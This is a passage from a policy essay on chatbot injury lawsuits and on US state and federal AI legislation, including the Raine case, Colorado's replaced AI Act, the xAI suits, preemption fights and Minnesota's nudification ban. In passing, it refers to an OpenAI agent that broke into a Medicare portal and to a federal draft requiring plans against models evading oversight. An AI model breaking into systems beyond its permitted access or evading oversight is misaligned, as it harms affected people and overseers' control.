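Neither point settles whether OpenAI is liable. A defendant can be liable for making a vulnerable person's condition worse if the plaintiff proves that the death would probably not have happened otherwise. A hundred referrals might show that the safeguards worked, or that the system detected the danger a hundred times and kept the conversation going. A jury would need to read the messages between the referrals. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and OpenAI (2025) says that the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

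On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 12 ChatGPT suits, including *Raine*, and recommended San Francisco as the site. Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases, which helps avoid repeated depositions and conflicting rulings. Murphy's order also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over.

Plaintiffs in seven other suits had requested coordination, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. OpenAI's support might suggest that it wanted to slow his case down, but coordination was probably good for most of the families, though bad for Adam's, which had sued first.

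By late July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In early December 2026, the Raines' case was apparently still pending more than 15 months after they sued, with no publicly reported trial date. A federal case over a murder and suicide may move separately, since a judge refused in April to pause it because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

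California courts can act much faster when a plaintiff asks for something narrow. In April a woman told OpenAI that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, and she sued the next day. The following Monday, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6 and hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Keeping one account locked was a minimal burden for OpenAI compared with redesigning ChatGPT for everyone.

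#### States sue over safety claims

State attorneys general have found a way around the problem of proving causation. On October 14, 2026, eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, joining Florida, which had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. A state suing over a deceptive claim has to show what the company told the public and that it was misleading, but does not usually have to prove that the product caused a particular death.

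The suits also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing its models to build dependency. Iowa turned part of its August warning about the Hugging Face attack into a legal claim by adding a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI now faces many of the same allegations in nine state courts, which may rule differently. But a developer cannot end state suits by settling with one family, and states can pay for experts a family could not afford.

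### How long the social media verdicts took

The social media cases suggest how long the chatbot cases could take. In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, according to the Associated Press's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth* (2026). The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. A New Mexico jury also found against Meta.

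The length of the delay depends on what counts as the first warning:

| Starting point | Approximate time to the Los Angeles verdict |
|---|---|
| 2011: the American Academy of Pediatrics warns of "Facebook depression" | 15 years |
| September 2021: the press publishes Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls | 4½ years |
| 2022: federal courts consolidate the lawsuits | 3½ to 4 years |

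Fifteen years is too harsh a measure, because the early evidence was thin and researchers still argue about how much harm social media does. But four and a half years is long enough for a 13-year-old to become an adult. The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what the other claims are worth but doesn't bind anyone else. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each won the same amount, the companies would owe them $12 billion, which explains why they fight so hard over a $6 million verdict.

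Some of the social media claims have failed. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Others produced results without a verdict, such as Meta's landmark settlement with state attorneys general in August.

Chatbot litigation has moved faster so far. Garcia's settlement came 23 months after her son's death and a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. Lawyers could draw on earlier work, since the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families in the chatbot cases, had already spent years challenging the design of social media platforms. A Los Angeles judge had held that those platforms were not "products" but allowed negligence claims to proceed. Families may therefore be able to hold OpenAI liable for negligence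 even if a court accepts that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

But people have also adopted chatbots faster than they adopted social media. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, over 200 million more than in March, according to the California petition. That growth happened in roughly the time between Adam Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit. A two-year wait for an answer about chatbots may expose more people than a much longer wait did in the early days of social media.

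### Illinois SB 3444 would limit developers' liability

Legislators could settle some of these questions by statute, in either side's favour, without waiting for an appeal. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These are catastrophes such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The bill would therefore not have blocked the Raines' lawsuit.

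According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the protection applies if the developer "did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harms" and publishes its safety protocol and transparency reports. Proving negligence or a product defect would no longer be enough to hold such a developer liable. The victims of a disaster would face some of the same difficulty as an Australian prosecutor in the Medicare case, who would have to prove what people at OpenAI knew or intended.

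A developer could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. According to BillTrack50, the act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land called this a notable shift for a company that had mostly resisted restrictive bills. The company had an obvious interest, but its support does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, particularly since the bill reached the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on February 18 and apparently stalled there. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass and that it set a "very low" bar.

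A rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. This rule would help a family like the Raines, although they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

### The AI LEAD Act would extend liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Its central provision would "classify AI systems as products", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. OpenAI could then no longer rely on the argument that ChatGPT is only a service, at least for claims under the act.

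PolicyRisk lists four grounds on which a victim could sue: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was "dangerous when sold". The victim would have to show that the claim is more likely true than not and that the causal link is sufficiently direct. Breaking a safety law would count as a defect. A jury could also sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself, which would help when nobody can explain why a model wrote what it did. The bill treats risks to users under 18 as unlikely to be open and obvious, so a company could not easily argue that a teenager should have recognized them.

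Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years. The act would override state law only where the two conflicted, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so states could probably keep stronger protections. The most contentious provision would apply the act to harm that occurred before it became law, if the victim sued afterward. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, says this raises due process and fairness concerns. A developer could reasonably object that it had designed and priced its product under different rules, though it should have expected that a carelessly designed chatbot might lead to a lawsuit.

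The supporters quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee include the Social Media Victims Law Center and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. They also have a financial interest, because trial lawyers usually take a share of what their clients win. The imbalance Olson described is less severe when lawyers can profit from representing a scattered public.

Despite their backing, the bill had not received a vote, according to WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, gained two more co-sponsors in March 2026, and apparently got no further. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Most bills die in committee whoever supports them, and the Illinois bill that OpenAI wanted seems to have stalled too, so the fates of the two bills give little support to the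 idea that developers control the timetable.

### The case for and against safe harbours

SB 3444 is a weak version of the safe harbours that Wilf-Townsend suggests as an alternative to years of litigation. One argument for safe harbours is that they provide certainty. A developer that knows what the law requires can budget for it, and a hospital can decide whether to use the developer's product without guessing how a jury might rule years from now.

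Safe harbours can also encourage safety measures that ordinary liability does not. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a developer with $20 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing one each year. Its expected liability is $200 million a year, because it cannot pay more than it has. A safety measure that halved the risk would save society $500 million a year but the developer only $100 million.

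Under ordinary liability, the developer would buy the measure for $80 million a year but refuse it at $150 million. If a safe harbour required the measure, the developer would accept it at $150 million, because it would escape the whole $200 million. At $300 million it would refuse with or without the safe harbour, although society would still gain from the purchase. If a safe harbour required only a published plan, the developer's only financial reasons to buy the measure would be its reputation and its own losses in a disaster.

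Whether a safe harbour works therefore depends on its conditions. These also have to be updated as the technology changes, since a test that was demanding for one generation of models may be trivial for the next. Legislators would probably need frontier developers' help to write the conditions, which risks the information capture Wagner described. A developer that has met the conditions also has less reason to do more, even when its own staff find a new danger.

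If the conditions are too weak, victims may go uncompensated. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring protected developers to pay into a compensation fund, like Haykel's "net". It could also give developers a presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity. An outside auditor would check the developer's safeguards, and a family could still win by proving that the company knew the safeguards did not work.

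## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

Unlike the liability bills in Illinois and Congress, Colorado's AI bill, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024. Known as the Colorado AI Act, it was the first broad AI law enacted by a US state. Legislators postponed the act and then, less than seven weeks before its new start date, replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, so no company ever had to comply with the original.

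Colorado's own leaders had wanted to change the act since 2024, before Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. xAI filed its suit five weeks before the governor signed the replacement, but that timing alone doesn't show that a frontier developer caused the act to be replaced.

### From signing to replacement

The 2024 act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the act's drafters borrowed partly from the European Union's AI Act. Colorado's act assigned some duties to developers, who make the systems, and others to deployers, the businesses that use them.

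State senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, less than a month before the session ended. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17 "with reservations". In his signing statement, he objected that the act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", and he urged legislators to reexamine it. In June, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, announced that they intended to revise the act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes officials' doubts at length, since they help xAI's case.

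Polis and Weiser could not get a revision passed. The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, and in May 2025 they joined a US senator, two members of the House and the mayor of Denver in asking for a delay until January 2027. In August 2025 Weiser called the act "really problematic", and legislators met in a special session. They considered repealing most of the act but only postponed it to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group, which published a draft replacement on March 17, 2026.

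xAI sued Weiser on April 9, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement suspending enforcement. Legislators passed SB 26-189 on May 12, the day before their session was due to end, and Polis signed it on May 14, with effect from January 1, 2027. Priebe and Riley (2026), in *Colorado’s AI Reset*, note that the bill went from introduction to signature within two weeks. Rodriguez sponsored it, as he had the original.

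### How the two laws differ

The comparison below draws mainly on accounts by two law firms: Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

| Provision | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
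| Impact assessments | Deployers must complete one every year and run a risk-management program | None |
| Notice to consumers | Detailed notices before and after a decision | A short notice beforehand, which can be a public one, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Human review | A right to appeal an adverse decision | Review by a trained person who can override the decision, where commercially reasonable |
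| Liability of developers and deployers | Joint and several | Each pays for its own share of the fault, and developers are generally not liable for uses they did not intend |
| Who may enforce | The attorney general only | The attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation |

The main loss is the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the 2024 act defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. The act would also have required a developer to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that its system had probably discriminated, and the new law does not. These reports would have helped detect discrimination, because a person turned down for a loan cannot see how the same system treated everyone else.

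Enforcement changed less. Baker McKenzie describes the 2024 act as silent on private lawsuits, but xAI's complaint quotes a clause that ruled them out. Coloradans therefore never had a right to sue under the act that its replacement could take away. The replacement adds a 60-day period for fixing violations. That provision expires in 2030, and the attorney general can skip the period for a company that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly.

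Frontier developers benefited considerably from a change in definitions. Under the old act, xAI considered its Grok model "high-risk" because recruiters, lenders and others can use it in consequential decisions. The new law covers a component's maker only if the maker designs, markets or documents the component for use in a decision-making system, or contracts for that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model and says nothing about hiring could probably stay outside the law, leaving the duties to the firms that build hiring tools on the model.

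### A rejected job applicant under each law

Suppose a 57-year-old woman applies for an office job in Denver. The employer's screening tool, built by a software firm, scores her 41 out of 100, and a manager rejects her after seeing the score. The tool marks people down for long periods out of work, which especially hurts older applicants. It has also misread one of her jobs as lasting two months instead of two years.

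Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to assess the tool every year, and the software firm would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. One of them might have found the problem before she applied. If neither fixed it, Weiser could have sought $20,000 per violation. If the tool had unlawfully rejected 500 people and a court counted each rejection separately, that would have come to $10 million. The applicant would have received notices and could have corrected the error and appealed.

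Under SB 26-189, an employer that uses an AI hiring tool can tell applicants about it with a prominent notice on its careers page. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can correct information such as the length of a previous job, though not the score itself, and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the rejection and must look at the evidence instead of deferring to the tool.

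If the misread job cost her the position, the new law might help her about as much as the old one, because it is more specific about what a review involves. It does much less than the old law about how the tool treats older people, since nobody has to check for age bias. She would have to suspect the bias herself and sue under existing discrimination law.

If she wins $100,000, the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the software firm 30%, and the employer is bankrupt, she would collect $30,000. With joint and several liability, she could have collected the full amount from the software firm. The new law does void contract terms that would let one company shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other.

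### xAI's and the Justice Department's constitutional claims

xAI challenged the 2024 act on four grounds, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarises:

- **Free speech.** The act would force xAI to retrain or constrain Grok to express Colorado's views on fairness, and to publish statements about discrimination that it would not otherwise make.
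- **Interstate commerce.** It would regulate AI development in other states whenever a system affected a single Colorado resident.
- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care" did not tell developers what to do and left the attorney general too much discretion.
- **Equal protection.** The act exempted AI used to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI considered state approval of discrimination.

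The Justice Department, acting through a task force that President Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws, made only an equal protection argument. It claimed that the exemption authorised discrimination and that the rest of the act compelled it. The department argued that companies facing liability for statistical disparities would adjust their models to even out the results, and that in hiring, where one person's gain is another's loss, this would mean discriminating against someone else. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, the department had never before intervened in a challenge to a state AI law.

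Colorado has not answered any of this in court. Its reply to xAI was due on June 12, but the April agreement suspended the deadline. Weiser's office declined to comment to Axios.

The state had reasonable arguments. The act prohibited only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, and it required reasonable care, not equal results. The employer in the example could stop penalising employment gaps without considering anyone's age in its hiring decisions. As for speech, discrimination law has long applied to employers who reject people in words, and a score that decides who gets an interview has little in common with an essay. In 2023 the Supreme Court also rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

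xAI was on firmer ground with the public statements the act required, since a state that dictates what a company publishes comes closer to regulating speech. The diversity exemption was vulnerable too, if a court read it as allowing employers to prefer applicants by race and not merely to advertise more widely. But a judge could probably have struck out the exemption and kept the rest.

xAI has done poorly in states that fought back. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed. Minnesota also kept its nudification ban in force. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification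 ban* (2026), the court found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" and criticised xAI for suing only days before the law was due to start. Neither law is very similar to Colorado's, and the judges ruled only on preliminary injunctions. Still, Colorado had a fair chance of keeping its act in force if it had been willing to defend it.

### An agreement not to enforce the next law either

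The April 27 order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from starting an investigation or enforcement action over violations of the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The ban covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction that xAI has yet to request. Weiser agreed to these terms before anyone had introduced the replacement, SB 26-189.

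The wording does not limit this protection to xAI, so it seems to cover every company subject to the law. Violations during the protected period would also stay protected after it ended, unless the court changed the order.

Lawyers have read xAI's deadline in different ways. Davis Wright Tremaine thought xAI had to file its motion by June 11, four weeks after Polis signed the new law. But the order can also mean that the motion is due 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to implement the law. The second reading is more likely to be right, because in mid-November the docket showed no motion and no sign that anyone thought xAI had missed a deadline.

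SB 26-189 requires Weiser to adopt some of those rules by January 1, 2027. His office published a draft on August 11 and a revised draft on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. As of early December, his office had apparently not issued the final version.

If Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI files its motion on January 28, and the judge takes two months to rule, the protected period would last until mid-April. A company that broke the law the following day could still have 60 days to fix the problem, so the first penalty would be unlikely before mid-June 2027, more than three years after Polis signed the original act. xAI could also decide that the new law no longer affects it and drop the case, which would let Weiser ask the court to lift the order sooner.

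### Why Colorado retreated

The lawsuit did not determine what the new law contains. The working group published its draft 23 days before xAI sued, and legislators adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Legislators had also considered repealing most of the original act in August of the previous year.

The Trump administration's influence is harder to rule out. The White House criticised the Colorado act in an executive order in December 2025, three months before the working group finished. Priebe and Riley note that the new law removed the provisions the order had most directly criticised. But in 2024, under a different president, Polis had made a similar complaint about regulating results. Priebe and Riley conclude that business pressure and the working group mainly drove the changes, while the lawsuit and federal pressure affected how quickly they happened.

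Even the effect on speed is uncertain. Legislators already had to act before their session ended on May 13 if they wanted to change a law due to take effect on June 30. If anything, the agreement with xAI gave them less reason to hurry, because it suspended enforcement whether or not they passed a bill. But a similar deadline in 2025 had led only to a postponement, and federal opposition may have persuaded some legislators that another one would just prolong the dispute.

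Businesses began lobbying before Polis signed the act. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned in 2024 that it would harm innovation. Olson's theory fits only loosely, because the act would have imposed costs on employers, banks, hospitals and others across the state. Many of them were local businesses that state politicians could not easily ignore.

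Colorado's leaders also feared losing investment. In their 2025 letter, they wrote of "driv[ing] business away from our state", a concern that resembles Ireland's dependence on foreign companies, which Culpepper discussed. xAI has no offices in Colorado, so it could not threaten to leave, and its leverage came from the courts and the federal government.

Industry worked to weaken the act. To call the result regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would also have to show that the change moved policy away from the public interest. That is difficult because the original act never took effect, so nobody knows how much discrimination it would have prevented. Polis also had his own reasons. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), he supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys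 general opposed.

The same legislators also passed a chatbot law in 2026, which takes effect on the same day as SB 26-189. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that operators will have to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for conversations about suicide. The law affects companies like OpenAI and xAI more directly than the rules on hiring and lending do. Frontier developers would hardly have let it pass if they had controlled the legislature. Culpepper's theory is a better explanation, since voters pay more attention to children and chatbots than to annual impact assessments.

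The delay only partly fits the feedback argument. The two postponements moved the start date back by 11 months in total, and business opposition was probably one reason for both. But elected officials publicly asked for the extra time, and many of them thought the act was badly written.

### Consumer groups and businesses are still fighting over the details

EPIC, a privacy group, regrets the loss of what it calls "important safety and testing requirements" and objects that many of the industries likely to use automated decisions are exempt. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms generally count as complying, and most health care providers are exempt from the main duties except when they use AI in employment decisions and some financial-aid decisions.

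SB 26-189 is weaker than the 2024 act, but according to Priebe and Riley, it drops the exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees. Some small firms may therefore face duties that they would have avoided under the earlier law.

Industry now wants more time and looser rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the duties start at least 12 months after Weiser publishes the final rules. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw fairly objected that this promise isn't binding. Still, the request for another year is odd, because the order in xAI's case already suspends enforcement. Businesses may doubt that the order protects them, or expect it to end soon.

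The most important dispute is about when an AI tool "materially influences" a decision, because the law applies only if it does. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume material influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. The business could rebut this by showing, for example, that someone had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption treats correlation as causation, since a manager may agree with a tool for his own reasons.

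Crenshaw has a point, but the alternative would be hard on the rejected applicant. Only the employer knows how much her score of 41 counted, and any manager can say afterward that they would have turned her down anyway. To protect proprietary models, Crenshaw also wants employers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, not the score itself, so she might never learn that she got 41.

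Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the draft rules a positive step, but EPIC testified at the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "avoid responsibility" for the harm they cause. If the final rules let an employer rely on a manager's word that he ignored the score, the employer may not have to explain the rejection.

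## The US federal campaign against state AI laws

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado under a presidential order to challenge state AI laws. The order was one of several attempts since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI or to replace their laws with a national one. Congress has so far declined to override the states. Opponents of state laws have done better in court, most recently against a Minnesota ban that had passed with one dissenting vote.

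### Why states write most of the rules

Congress has passed very few laws specifically about AI. In the Senate, most contested bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both houses must then agree on one text, and the president can veto it. In most states, one party holds both chambers and the governor's office, and a simple majority is usually enough to pass a bill.

States can also legislate on health, safety and business conduct without federal permission, because the Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Only a federal law or the Constitution can stop them. California has particular influence because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there, and no developer wants to give up customers in California.

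### What California and New York gave up

SB 1047, California's first bill on frontier developers, passed the legislature in August 2024 but never became law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company now sues states over their AI laws, supported it.

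Legislators dropped a proposed new regulator to satisfy critics, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not how people used them, so it could fail to cover a small model doing something dangerous. Many industry opponents had made the same point, but it is reasonable, and it would be hard to prove that Newsom didn't believe it.

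Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report favoured making developers disclose more and having outsiders verify the disclosures. SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, deals mainly with disclosure. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

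An earlier version would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, which technology companies considered too burdensome. Legislators removed the requirement in the last weeks of the session. Without an auditor, a developer could publish a good plan and ignore it, and the state might learn of this only from a whistleblower or an accident.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for something closer to California's law. She signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it early the next year. The amended act drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3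 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's usual 15 days.

Industry pressure clearly weakened both laws, but that alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. New York's change has a plausible public justification, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to judge before a model's release and matching California's law reduces duplication. The loss of California's audits is harder to defend, because auditors would have had more than four years to prepare, even if they were not ready in 2025.

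### Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium

Developers would not need to lobby over the details of each state AI law if Congress stopped states from enforcing such laws. Supporters of this idea have made four main attempts to put it into effect.

| Attempt | Legal mechanism | Main backers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | A ban on enforcing state AI laws, which senators turned into a condition on federal funds | Senator Ted Cruz, the White House and large technology companies | The House passed it in May, and the Senate removed it on July 1 |
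| Defence bill, late 2025 | A preemption clause in the annual defence authorisation bill | House majority leader Steve Scalise and President Trump | Republican leaders dropped it in early December |
| Executive order, December 11, 2025 | Instructions to federal agencies to sue states, restrict grants and consider national rules | Trump and his adviser David Sacks | The Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026 |
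| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, June 2026 | Three years of express preemption, combined with federal safety duties | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four colleagues | Congress has not passed it |

The moratorium began as a clause in the House's large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, while leaving general laws in place. Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the clause so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to receive a share of new federal money.

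Republicans were divided over the moratorium, and many Republican governors objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support within about a day. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. The vote was still a heavy defeat for some of the richest companies in the world, though not all developers had wanted the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued against it, and his company later endorsed SB 53. Of the cases considered so far, the moratorium is the clearest attempt to lengthen the legal lag. It failed after parents' groups, musicians and state officials had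 made it a public controversy, as Culpepper's theory would predict.

Later that year Scalise and Trump tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which members of Congress are reluctant to vote down. Members of both parties objected again, and the final bill did not include it.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* a few days after the defence bill's text came out without preemption. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard and told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

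None of these instructions cancelled a state law. An executive order directs officials who work for the president, so it does not bind state officials such as the governor of California. The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. An agency's regulations can also override state law, but only if Congress has given the agency the power to make them.

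The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. President George W. Bush had directed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners to carry out an international court's judgment. The justices held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor the treaties had given the president that power. Trump had a weaker basis for overriding a state AI law, since Congress had considered overriding such laws in 2025 and decided against it.

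Each tool in the order has limits. The task force can sue only if a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law, and a judge decides whether it does. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork rules makes it harder to argue that a law is invalid just because it affects business in other states. Congress must authorise any conditions on federal grants, and those conditions must be clear to states before they accept the money. The Federal Communications Commission would have to show that a statute written mainly for telephones and broadcasting gives it authority over AI.

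The order may have had more effect as a threat. A state attorney general who defends an AI law must now budget for litigation against the federal government as well as a developer, and a legislator in a poor rural state may not want to risk its broadband grant. The threat may have influenced Colorado's agreement to suspend enforcement, though the state's leaders already wanted to replace their law.

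### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. The preemption would end after three years.

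Unlike the moratorium, the draft would replace the state laws it removed with federal duties. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased models and respond to serious incidents. The framework would also have to cover models that the company uses only internally, like the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, and address the risk that such a model evades oversight.

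Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. The new federal standards would include auditing, which California had given up, and state attorneys general could enforce them. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a developer that left a violation uncorrected for 30 days could owe $30 million. Under SB 53, it could owe $1 million if a court treated the lapse as a single violation.

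Under the draft, a bereaved family like the Raines could probably still sue, because negligence law does not specifically regulate AI development. Colorado's new rules on hiring tools would probably also survive, since they mostly concern use. California's training-data law, AB 2013, would not survive, so the draft would give xAI what it had not won by suing over that law.

The line between development and use is not always clear. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A developer could comply by retraining the model, then argue that the state was regulating development. Several safety groups thought the preemption would reach further in practice than its sponsors claimed. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum protections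 into a federal maximum.

The sponsors said they wanted comments before introducing a formal bill. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### xAI v. Ellison

Minnesota's dispute with xAI concerns nudification, a harm that few people defend. In February 2026, three women told a state House committee that a man they had trusted had used AI to make pornographic images of them. He had targeted more than 80 women. One of the three said he had been her husband's best friend for 20 years, and another had found out in June 2024.

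The women's testimony appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The brief also cites an estimate that a new image tool on a social media site produced about 3 million sexualised images in its first 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The Office has identified the tool as Grok, xAI's chatbot.

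#### What the ban requires

The Minnesota law, HF 1606, applies to companies that own or control a website, app or other software. It bars them from letting users create an image that shows an intimate part not shown in the original picture, if the person is identifiable and a reasonable viewer would believe the body part was that person's. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for damages.

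Legislators targeted the toolmaker partly because more than half of victims do not know who made the images, according to evidence given to the legislature. The ban helps with this problem because a company can usually tell whether its tool made an image, even when nobody can identify the person who requested it.

Minnesota's nudify ban also removes the need to prove intent, and xAI describes it as a strict-liability rule (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Roughly a thousand violations at the maximum penalty would use up the more than half a billion dollars that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside for litigation over Grok's images and other claims.

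#### The First Amendment claim

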